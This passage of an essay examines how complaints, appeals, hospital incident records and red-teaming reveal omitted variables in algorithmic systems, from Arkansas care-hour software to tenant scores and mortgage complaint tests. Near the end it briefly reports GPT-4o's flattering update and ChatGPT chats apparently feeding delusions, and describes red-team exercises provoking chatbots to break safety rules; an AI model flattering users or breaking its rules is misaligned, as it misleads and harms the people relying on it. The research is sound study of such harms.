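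Finding an omission this way is expensive. For the first case alone, Legal Aid asked the court for about $160,000 in fees and costs and received $83,787, according to Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

### Resident doctors and Stanford's first vaccines

In December 2020, residents at Stanford's hospital took only days to expose an omission in the formula the hospital used to choose who would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine. Seven of the more than 1,300 residents were on the resulting list. Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and many of those at Stanford regularly treated Covid patients.

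The chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders on a Thursday night, residents protested on Friday morning, and Stanford apologised the same day, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported. Stanford then dropped the formula and gave residents more of the early doses.

The formula left out contact with Covid patients. A diagram obtained by *MIT Technology Review* showed that staff earned points for their age and for how common Covid was in their job and department, whether or not those infections came from patients. Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that residents had heard they were at a disadvantage because they rotate between departments and so had no assigned "location". Their age also counted against them, since most residents are young. The epidemiologist Whitney Robinson, quoted in Government Technology,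 gave the example of executives working from home who would rank ahead of 29-year-olds in the emergency department.

People wrote the algorithm's rules by hand, as PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* points out, so training data did not cause this omission.

The residents immediately identified patient contact as the missing variable because they could compare themselves with senior colleagues who had worked from home since March and were on the list. A single resident who missed out would have learned little, because 5,000 doses couldn't cover everyone. But only seven of the 1,300 residents were on the list, which is hard to explain by chance, and they could discover this because they worked in the same building. Applicants whom a lender has refused don't know each other, so they can't make the same comparison.

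The designers may also have known about the error before the release. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the residents wrote that they understood somebody had identified it on Tuesday and decided not to correct it before then. If so, the complaint mainly forced the hospital to act on an omission that was already known. Like OpenAI after the complaints about GPT-4o, Stanford could reverse its decision quickly, and it had no reason to prefer the faulty version.

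The designers would probably also have found the omission by asking residents, supervising doctors or department chairs beforehand, since any of them could have said that residents have no fixed location. A resident quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* said that all three groups had been left out of the decision.

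### The Apple Card complaint

People can correctly notice a problem with a decision but blame the wrong variable. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service staff couldn't explain the gap. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said he and his wife had a similar one. Hansson called the card's algorithm sexist, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation of Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

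The department published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* 16 months later, in March 2021. It analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit records received similar results. Among the couples who complained, differences in credit scores, debts and payment history explained the different limits. However, the department criticised the bank for explaining its decisions poorly.

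The bank assessed each spouse's own credit record, although many of these couples had assumed that a lender would treat them alike because they shared their money. A person who mainly uses a card in her spouse's name may build a weaker record of her own. The omitted variable, if there was one, was the household's shared finances.

The complaint and the finding can both be partly right. Suppose the bank gives a credit limit of $10,000 to people who are the main holder of another card and $4,000 to everyone else. If 70% of husbands and 40% of wives are main holders, the average limit is $8,200 for husbands and $6,400 for wives. The bank doesn't use sex to set limits, and men and women with the same record get the same limit, but a wife may get a lower limit than her husband even if she is as likely to repay.

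A comparison of people with similar records can rule out one kind of discrimination, but it can't show whether those records describe women's risk as accurately as men's. Testing that would require comparing how often men and women with the same limit or score repay. Hansson's tweets showed only that one couple's limits were far apart, which could have resulted from any of several faults or happened without one.

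The bank raised Hansson's wife's limit soon after he complained, which helped one customer but did not establish why her limit had been low. In 2021, Apple began letting two people co-own an account so that both could build a credit record from it, which addressed the cause the regulator had found but not the one Hansson had alleged.

### Housing vouchers and tenant scores

Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, pointed to a much more specific omission. When she applied for a flat in 2021, the landlord's agent turned her down because a company, SafeRent Solutions, had given her too low a score. Louis had some debts, but she had paid her rent on time for more than 16 years and had a housing voucher, so the government would pay much of her rent. The agent told her it didn't accept appeals.

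Louis and another tenant sued in 2022. They argued that the score counted debts unrelated to rent but not vouchers, and that it therefore hurt Black and Hispanic renters, who are more likely to use vouchers.

A voucher might matter because it reduces the share of the rent that the tenant has to pay. Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month and there is a 20% chance that the tenant won't pay her share. Without a voucher, the landlord can expect to lose $400 a month. If a voucher covers $1,500, the expected loss is only $100, even though the tenant is no more reliable. A score that estimates her reliability correctly but ignores the voucher could still mislead the landlord about how much rent to expect.

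SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled. Under the agreement, which a federal judge approved in November 2024, it paid about $2.3 million and agreed not to score applicants with vouchers for five years unless outside experts validated a new score. The settlement removed the score rather than adding the missing input. Because the case settled, no court decided whether leaving out vouchers had made the scores wrong. The plaintiffs' diagnosis is plausible and precise, but unlike the one in Arkansas, it was never confirmed by redoing the calculation.

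### What notices and formulas disclose

Louis knew she had a voucher, but she needed to learn that the score didn't account for it. Applicants often don't get that information under American disclosure rules. For example, a lender must give reasons for refusing credit, but those reasons can't include an input it never considered.

Suppose a lender refuses Ruth credit in a letter that lists a short credit history and a debt in collections but doesn't mention rent. She can't tell from the letter whether the lender has rent data. The lender may have counted her rent record in her favour and still refused her for other reasons. Lenders also usually give only a few reasons, because the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's regulation advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

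Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects a rental applicant because of a screening report must name the company that supplied it. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors, but a dispute can't add an input to the screening formula. The Act also doesn't require the landlord to explain the decision.

The constitutional right to due process requires states to give reasons for decisions about public benefits, but courts differ on how much detail is enough. Brown and colleagues compare several rulings. An Idaho court required the state to disclose the scores an assessor had given each person, but not to disclose that a budget tool had used them. The Arkansas court required the state to refer to the relevant items in the assessment, the person's group and the algorithm. Even that might not have exposed the coding error, because a woman with cerebral palsy could have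 checked that the nurse had recorded her condition and still not known that the software handled it wrongly.

People can diagnose an omission more exactly when they obtain the formula or the evidence behind it. Idaho cut some disabled people's care budgets by as much as 42% and refused to release its formula, which it called a trade secret, so those affected knew only that their budgets had fallen. After a lawsuit, the court learned that officials had built the tool from 733 of 3,512 records, because the rest were incomplete or unreliable, and hadn't updated it each year as they should have.

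West Virginia also kept its factors and weights secret. In 2016 a court ruled that this was unfair, but it didn't find that the budgets were wrong. When Houston used an undisclosed algorithm in dismissing teachers, a court similarly objected that the teachers couldn't check their scores. Proving secrecy was enough to win both cases, but it couldn't reveal which variable, if any, was missing.

Having a formula may not be enough to understand it. Arkansas officials had theirs all along and couldn't explain it. Meredith learned more from a calculator that let her see how the score changed. A working copy of the formula lets people change one answer at a time, and if it has no box for a housing voucher, they can see immediately that the score ignores vouchers.

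Narayanan and colleagues note that public information about the liver score featured its inputs prominently, while the problem lay in what it predicted. A list of inputs therefore wouldn't have exposed the score's main fault. A useful disclosure would have to cover what the system predicts, over what period, and how the prediction leads to a decision.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found that auditors in each of them had some way to see confidential information, which suggests that such access isn't an unusual demand. Outsiders who examine AI systems often lack it, even though outsiders have exposed many of the best-known harms. Raji and colleagues warn that audits inside a company tend to follow the concerns of its customers and regulators rather than those of the people its systems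 affect.

A similar dispute to Arkansas's has arisen in Nebraska. The state adopted an interRAI assessment for people with developmental disabilities, and by September 2026 nearly 900 of them had lost funding for daily care, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Ohio and Indiana were also introducing the assessment. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed that spring, in which a supporting lawyer argued that people need a real chance to identify what the system misses about their needs. In August the state hired a consultant to review the tool, according to Dunker's *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (2026).

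### Omissions that never become cases

All five cases are public because somebody managed to attract attention. They would look the same whether complaints exposed nine in ten harmful omissions or one in a thousand, so we can't use them to estimate recall, the share of harmful omissions that complaints expose. To estimate it, researchers would need to compile a list of harmful omissions without relying on complaints, then check how many of them complaints had also exposed.

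The people who succeeded were also unusually well placed to complain. Stanford's residents had a council to write for them and reporters at their protest. Hansson had a large following online. Ledgerwood had already dealt with the state over his care hours and knew which lawyer to call. A tenant with the same grievance as Louis but no lawyer would have looked for another flat.

Luck also helped expose the diabetes omission. If De Liban hadn't asked Fries to redo one woman's calculation, the error might have lasted until the state changed software. If another state made a similar error and nobody sued, there would be no case to study.

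After the cerebral palsy error was discovered, Arkansas officials discussed by email what they owed the people who had lost hours. Some suggested that those who hadn't appealed had given up their right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department hadn't found. One official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

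## Who reports harm and what complaint data can show

De Liban's question to the Arkansas officials applies to any count of complaints. People can't report a fault they don't know about, and many who do know about one say nothing. Ruth's refusal alone can't show whether her lender's model has a fault. A thousand complaints about refusals might, if they came mostly from one kind of applicant. But the number of complaints from a group depends both on how often its members are harmed and on their *reporting rate*, the share of harmed people who report it. If one group complains a lot, the lender may be treating its members badly, or they may just be quick to complain.

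### A group's share of the complaints

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, proposed a test that compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants are under 30, and they send 35% of the complaints. The ratio is 1.75, and it has two parts:

share of complaints ÷ share of applicants = relative harm × relative reporting

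Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all applicants. Relative reporting is the group's number of complaints per case of harm, divided by the same figure for all applicants. Complaint data give only the product of the two, so estimating relative harm requires assuming a limit on relative reporting. If applicants under 30 complain at 1.75 times the average rate, and no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of complaints per case of harm, then applicants under 30 must suffer at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average rate of harm.

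The test can also miss a badly harmed group. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 2,000 of them from one neighbourhood. The lender wrongly refuses 10% of all applicants but 20% of those from the neighbourhood, so 400 of the 1,000 people wrongly refused live there. Overall, 20% of the people wrongly refused complain, but only 10% of those in the neighbourhood do. The neighbourhood therefore accounts for 40 of the 200 complaints, or 20%, which matches its share of applicants. The test doesn't flag the neighbourhood because its applicants are wrongly refused at twice the average rate, but those refused complain at half the average rate.

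Some complaints also come from people who were not harmed. Dai and colleagues show how to account for these complaints, again by making assumptions. Suppose a group's ratio is 1.5, its unharmed members complain as often as the average applicant, and its harmed members complain twice as often. Then half of the group must have been harmed.

Someone who checks dozens of groups after each complaint will soon see an alarming ratio by chance. One version of the test guards against this with imaginary bets. It starts with $1 for each group and bets that the next complaint will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of complaints were at the alarm threshold. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and the threshold is a ratio of 2, or 20% of complaints. Each complaint from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it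 by 0.8.

If the group's true share is 20%, the money stays level on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and an alarm set at $290 for each, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%. If the true share is 40%, the money typically grows by about 11% per complaint and passes $290 after about 56 complaints. The actual test also adjusts the size of its bets as complaints come in.

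### Tests on vaccine reports and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried three versions of the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the American database of vaccine side effects, and the researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and the threshold. This would have happened between late February and late April 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 were flagged next, after 241 to 612 reports, mostly in May, when regulators authorised a vaccine for the younger part of that age group.

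Researchers later confirmed that young men were most at risk, so the test found the right group. Dai and colleagues knew in hindsight which side effect to look for, although early case studies could have pointed to it. The test also can't separate a vaccine's effect from a group's ordinary rate of an illness, so a group prone to myocarditis for other reasons would stand out too.

Their second trial used 2019 mortgage applications to three of the largest American lenders. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and formed 115 groups by combining race, sex and age. These applicants had no way to report such harm, so the researchers simulated three patterns of complaint. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, those with the weakest finances were the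 most likely to complain. The table shows the average number of complaints the betting test needed before it flagged any group.

| Alarm threshold | Mostly healthy finances | Everyone refused | Mostly weak finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

A higher threshold allows for larger differences in how readily groups complain, but it takes far more complaints to reach. At the highest threshold, one of the 100 runs with the first pattern had raised no alarm after 40,000 complaints.

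The test raised an alarm soonest when complaints were least reliable, because some groups then sent up to 2.7 times the average number of complaints per case of harm. Even so, the first group flagged at the lowest threshold suffered about 1.65 times the average rate of harm. A faster version of the test needed only 60 to 85 complaints at that threshold, but it was less accurate at identifying groups with high rates of harm. In one setting, the first group it flagged had, on average, only 1.05 times the average rate of harm.

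These figures also depend on a rough definition of harm. A lender can have a good reason to refuse someone with a healthy debt ratio. If more people in one group have healthy ratios than in another, that group will have more of these refusals even when the lender treats everyone alike.

### When nobody recorded the variable

The test identifies who is being harmed, but it doesn't identify what the system left out. It also covers only groups that can be defined by recorded traits. VAERS reports didn't include race, so Dai and colleagues couldn't have found a side effect concentrated in one racial group.

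This seriously limits the test's ability to detect harm from omitted inputs. Suppose a lender ignores rent records and receives 1,000 complaints, 900 of them from people who have always paid their rent on time. The complaint form asks for age, sex and race, and punctual renters are equally common in every group. Each group's ratio will be close to 1, so the test will find nothing, even though those 900 complaints have the same cause. The pattern will appear only in the free text, where hundreds of people have written that they never missed a month's rent.

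Calculating a ratio requires both a question about rent on the form and the share of *all* applicants who pay their rent on time. A lender that never collected rent records would have to estimate that share by surveying a sample of applicants, including those it approved.

### Who complains and who doesn't

Many people harmed by medicines and frauds never appear in official records. A review of 37 studies from 12 countries, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, found that a median of 94% of drug side effects went unreported. Even severe harm often goes unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction over six years. But one Australian centre filed reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so the rate depends heavily on where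 people are treated.

A reporting rate of 6% would slow Dai's test but wouldn't distort its results if every group reported at the same rate. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018) found that groups report at different rates. Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, used nine fraud cases in which the authorities had both the company's customer list and the complaints about it. In one case, 12.3 million victims lost less than $100 each and sent about one complaint for every 2,900 victims. In another, victims lost about $2,800 each and sent one complaint for every seven victims.

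Raval then compared zip codes, adjusting for income, education, age and other traits. As the Black share of residents rose from 0% to 100%, complaints per victim fell by 61%. The same rise in the Hispanic share went with a 43% fall. An entirely Black area would therefore need about 2.6 times as many victims as an equally populous area with no Black residents to produce the same number of complaints. This ratio is close to the one in the invented neighbourhood whose complaints raised no alarm.

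If the gap arose because people in these areas don't know where to complain, it should be smaller when victims have lost thousands of dollars and have good reason to find out. In Black areas it was larger, at 80% in cases with large losses and 52% in those with small ones. In Hispanic areas it fell from 76% in cases with small losses to 47% in those with large ones, which is still substantial. Mistrust of government doesn't explain the gap well either, since complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed a similar pattern. Raval found limited evidence for a broader sense of exclusion from society. The data describe areas, so they can't show what any individual victim was thinking.

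Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found in FTC surveys that victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. That rate is far higher than those in Raval's cases, which suggests that many people complain, but not to anyone who adds their complaint to a public record.

An analyst who knows how reporting rates differ can correct for the differences by giving more weight to complaints from people who seldom complain. Under Raval's weights, a complaint from a majority-Black area counts about twice as much as one from the median area. In the unweighted figures for 2015, heavily Black areas had only slightly more complaints per head than areas with few Black residents. After weighting, their estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high.

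Weights from nine fraud cases may not suit other harms or other agencies. In a separate study of millions of complaints, Raval found that the CFPB, the regulator for household finance, receives complaints from Black and college-educated areas at much higher rates than the FTC or the Better Business Bureaus do. The CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract* (2021) also reports that complaints from richer and whiter areas were more often about taking out loans or managing loans in good standing. An agency that reads only the most common complaints may therefore learn mostly about the problems of people who already have loans.

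Uneven reporting can also affect where officials look for problems. Raji and colleagues observe that public inspectors, who can't visit everyone, often use complaints to decide where to go. People who complain less may then get fewer inspections, so inspectors may miss the harms these people didn't report.

### Estimating the reports that never arrive

Researchers rarely have a list of victims. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) describes a method that works without one, provided several people can report the same problem. If a city receives few reports of damaged trees from a neighbourhood, the trees may be healthy or the residents may not be reporting damage. The first report about a tree proves that the problem exists, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people there report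 such problems.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported trees, and each tree waits ten days for an inspection after the first report, making 1,000 days of waiting in each neighbourhood. Residents send 200 further reports in that time in the first neighbourhood and 50 in the second, so the estimated rates are 0.2 and 0.05 reports per tree per day. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the average delay before a first report is one divided by that rate, or 5 days in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. We can also use these rates to estimate how many problems are never reported. If a problem lasts ten days and then goes away, the chance that nobody reports it is 14% in the first neighbourhood and 61% in the second.

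Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition takes 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Damage to roots, sewers or pavements is harder to see, and the first report took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster. For the highest-risk trees, the time from damage to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. The parks department has considered inspecting areas that report slowly without waiting for a call.

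The method needs several people to report the same problem independently, so it doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. Ruth's refused loan is also private, since nobody else sees her application and reports it. A chatbot that gives the same dangerous answer to thousands of strangers is more like a damaged tree, because many people can report it independently. The researchers suggest that their method could work for reports of software bugs.

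### What appeals can show

Someone checks each appeal and records a verdict, which often doesn't happen with complaints. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, patients need the insurer's approval before receiving some kinds of care. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

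These figures are compatible with very different error rates. About 9% of denials were wrong if every unappealed denial was correct, but 81% were wrong if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true rate may well lie in between, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but only a review of a random sample of unappealed denials could determine it.

A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer's rule was flawed, either. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the necessary documents. In that case, the appeal supplies missing information about one patient, but the insurer learns nothing about what its rule leaves out.

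Reversal rates also depend on who hears the appeal. In 2024, they ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. (The 67% covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7%.) When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers take more care over appeals. If so, a high reversal rate partly reflects a good appeals process. Nearly all the Arkansas home-care appeals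 failed at one stage even though the software contained errors, so a low reversal rate doesn't prove that the original decisions were good.

The insurers publish their figures without breaking them down by type of care or giving reasons for reversals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* shows that they deny requests for care after a hospital stay, such as a place in a nursing facility, at a much higher rate than requests in general. The overall denial rate does not show this difference, which would be a good place to start looking for an omitted variable.

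### What patients notice and staff don't

Hospitals record things going wrong in staff reports and patient complaints. In *Getting the whole story*, Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) compared these records at a large London hospital over five years. They searched 81,077 staff reports for incidents involving the 5,265 patients who had complained, and found 446 events that both sides had reported. Complaints covered only 0.6% of the incidents that staff recorded, though most of the others were probably minor. The shared events were more serious than usual, and in 27.6% of them, staff filed the report because the patient had raised a concern.

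The complaints about these events also described 582 related problems that staff hadn't reported, while staff had reported 127 that the patients hadn't mentioned. Patients said that 23.5% of the problems only they had reported contributed to significant harm, while staff said this of 0.8% of theirs. Patients wrote about scans that never took place and warnings that doctors ignored, while staff mostly recorded problems such as medication errors and pressure sores. The comparison favours patients somewhat, because the researchers searched only the period that each complaint covered.

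Staff can't easily report something they didn't do, especially if they never knew it was needed. Gillespie and Reader (2018) looked for such "blind spots" in 1,110 complaints from across England. LSE's *Patient complaints reveal quality and safety 'blind spots' in healthcare delivery* (2018) reports that they were particularly useful for finding problems before admission, such as cancelled appointments, and after discharge. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* found the same blind spots, including errors of omission. Only the patient is present for all of her treatment, just as only Ruth knows both what the lender decided and what happened to her afterwards.

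Patients were less able to explain why things went wrong, and the best explanations often combined the two records. One patient complained of receiving a diagnosis two months after the scan. Staff then found in the notes that the scan had shown a mass but nobody had alerted the urologist. Van Dael and colleagues found complementary accounts like these for about a quarter of the shared events.

In nearly half of cases, the two sides disagreed about the cause. They also disagreed about severity. Of 78 events that patients said had caused major harm or death, staff had recorded 69% as near misses or as causing little or no harm. The study doesn't establish who was right. Patients may blame a surgeon for a known risk of an operation, while staff may fear blame or not know how the patient fared a year later. If a hospital trained a model on staff reports, its labels would leave out much of the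 harm patients describe.

### Reading what people write

Van Dael and colleagues used the Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool, which sorts each problem into one of seven categories, such as safety, communication or listening, and rates the harm. Agreement between two people using it was 0.69 on the broad area of a problem, 0.63 on the harm and 0.55 on the specific category, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good enough to compare wards or years, but the categories are fixed, like the options in a closed question, so a reader would have to put a complaint about something entirely new under the nearest category.

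Software can instead group texts by similarity, without a list of categories. Anthropic's Clio system sorts conversations with Claude into clusters, which Claude then labels. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, note that Clio can find unanticipated uses, but that it analyzes ordinary conversations rather than reports of problems. It may therefore miss harm that users never mention to the chatbot, such as bad advice they followed and regretted a month later.

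An analysis of posts on Reddit, a discussion site, found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted the change almost as it happened, but they couldn't have told from the posts how many people used ChatGPT this way or whether the new model caused the increase.

Reading complaints can suggest what to count. If a regulator's staff notice that many refused applicants mention rent, they can add a question about rent to the complaint form and then compare renters' share of complaints with their share of applicants. They should use only later complaints for this test, because any 500 letters will contain some coincidences, and testing an idea on the letters that suggested it will tend to confirm it.

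### Complaint databases and AI

How a complaint is handled depends on the database's purpose. The CFPB sends each complaint about a financial company to that company, which must respond. Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that this system concentrates on resolving individual cases, and that they knew of no enforcement action or law that came from analyzing the complaints together. Ruth might get an answer, or even her loan, without any change to the lender's model. Officials who run VAERS, by contrast, watch for side effects that appear unusually often and investigate them. *Learning from complaints in healthcare* found that improvements prompted by complaints seldom go beyond "putting out fires", so hospitals seem to be closer to the CFPB than to VAERS.

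Publishing complaints can still affect where people apply for mortgages. Dou and Roh, in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, found that after the CFPB opened its database to the public in 2013, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more mortgage complaints. The effect was stronger where borrowers were more financially sophisticated and had more lenders to choose from. Losing applications gives banks a reason to reduce complaints, but they could do that either by treating borrowers better or by avoiding borrowers who are likely to complain.

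For AI systems, Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*. People report their own experiences with one particular system, someone combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action agreed in advance. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The EU's AI Act provides for individual reports of harm, but a right to complain doesn't by itself ensure that anyone looks for patterns in the complaints.

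The best-known AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about AI systems of any kind, such as a police force's use of banned facial recognition. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) drew on one of the largest, the AIAAIC Repository, which had more than 1,500 entries based on press, legal, research and other reports. They observe that the public often fails to report AI harms. These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them because they don't record how many people used each system without trouble.

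Complaints on social media sometimes fill the gap. Dai and colleagues think public complaints were essential in getting OpenAI to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, and that likes and reposts on Twitter helped by showing how many users agreed. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose long conversations with ChatGPT had apparently fed spiritual delusions. National magazines covered these accounts, but OpenAI made no comparable response. The problem was harder to fix than one bad update, and there was no funny screenshot of it that millions of people could recognise from their own chats. Complaints about a fault that affects few users, or takes months to do harm, are unlikely to spread in this way.

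Two projects have collected evidence more deliberately. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install an extension that let them report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of those videos, and the project newly found that people who didn't speak English fared worst. FairFare gathers pay records from ride-hailing drivers, and according to Dai and colleagues, its figures helped drivers to organise and led to legislation. Many drivers had already suspected that they were underpaid, but none could have proved it from their own earnings alone.

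Who runs a reporting channel also limits what people can learn from it. A developer can compare reports with its own records and change the system, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body can apply legal or public pressure but knows little beyond what people send. To run Dai's test on a lender, a charity would need figures on all the lender's applicants, including those who never complained. It would also have to decide what to ask people who report harm. Dai and colleagues' example form records an applicant's demographic details and a claim of possible discrimination, so Ruth would have nowhere to mention her rent.

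## Red-teaming by affected groups

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's failures, before or after its release. With a working copy of the lender's model, for example, Ruth could discover that it had no input for her rent, even if no form had a question about it. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a "red" team attacked and a "blue" team defended. Testers may imitate malicious users, or they may use the system normally to see whether it still fails.

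People from an affected group might know better than others which situations to try, and might recognise harms that others would overlook. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) measured these two advantages separately.

### Finding failures and recognising them

In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it break its developer's safety rules. A program wrote their instructions, which specified the rule to target and how aggressive to be. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group by race, gender or both. The researchers split these conversations evenly between testers who belonged to the group and testers who didn't. Other people then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and the researchers again compared members of the group with non-members.

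| | Members of the group | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Testers: broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Testers: broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Raters: saw a breach of the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Raters: saw a breach of the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference in hate speech ratings was too large to attribute to chance. So group membership helped people recognise some harms, but there is no clear sign that it helped them provoke any.

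The experiment left little room for members to use what they knew, because the instructions already specified the rule and the group. It also measured how often testers succeeded, not whether they found anything new, so ten members who each found a different fault would have the same success rate as ten non-members who all found the same one.

In the written reasons for their ratings, members more often objected to indirect allusions and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Non-members were more likely to mention a disclaimer or refusal when they judged a conversation acceptable. But non-members also seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment, so a panel of only members might have missed some of those cases.

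### How the choice of raters changes the verdict

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most projects of this kind use only three to five raters per conversation. But in one part of the dataset, 104 Americans of varied age, gender and race each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that replied cheerfully to a mention of lynching. Of the 25 White raters, 36% judged the reply unsafe, as did 70% of the 23 Black raters. A company that hired five raters and followed the majority would label the reply unsafe about 25% of the time if they judged as these White raters did, and about 84% of the time if they judged as the Black raters did.

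Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their point, so the gap isn't typical. Across 1,340 conversations, they found that race and gender affected ratings in combination, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous raters seemed especially sensitive to the more harmful conversations, though only ten took part.

Recruiting a varied panel may not help if a majority vote then hides its members' disagreements. It also doesn't replace expertise. A safety expert disagreed with the majority of the varied panel on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30%, only the expert thought the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the panel's majority did. These figures don't show who was right. The experts wrote the guidelines for raters and may have applied them more strictly. The 4% (about 14 conversations) are the most useful for finding omissions, because the panel may have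 noticed something the guidelines lacked.

### What testers don't think to try

Weidinger and colleagues also compared red-teaming conversations with ones that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. The red-teaming conversations came from their own exercise, an earlier one by Anthropic and a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. The researchers sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by subject. A cluster about advice and recommendations contained about 30% of the user-flagged conversations, compared with less than 1% of the red-teaming ones. Another 13% of the user-flagged conversations concerned images and software, compared with about 0.1% of the red-teaming ones.

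Some of the gap arises because the chatbots differed and because *STAR*'s testers couldn't upload files, as real users sometimes can. But people whose task is to attack a chatbot also seem to think of crime, hatred and private data rather than the ordinary bad advice that users complain about. Harm from leaving out a value such as a user's long-term welfare is more likely to show up in that advice.

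Giving testers more freedom may not solve this. The Anthropic and DEF CON exercises had more open instructions than *STAR*, but their conversations clustered just as much, around different subjects.

### From a bad output to a missing variable

A tester who gets a bad output still has to show that it recurs, find out what it depends on and work out which part of the system caused it. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off with GPT-4o but didn't get as far as identifying the flattery.

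Testers can learn what an output depends on by changing one detail of a request at a time. But, as with Amazon's hiring tool, this doesn't show whether the cause is a biased label or a missing input. Someone would need access to the training data to find out.

Some harms don't appear in any single output. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks. Its categories include *representational* harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group, and *allocative* harms, such as the unfair distribution of loans or jobs. A tester can often see a demeaning portrayal in one answer, but one refused loan can't show that a lender treats a neighbourhood unfairly.

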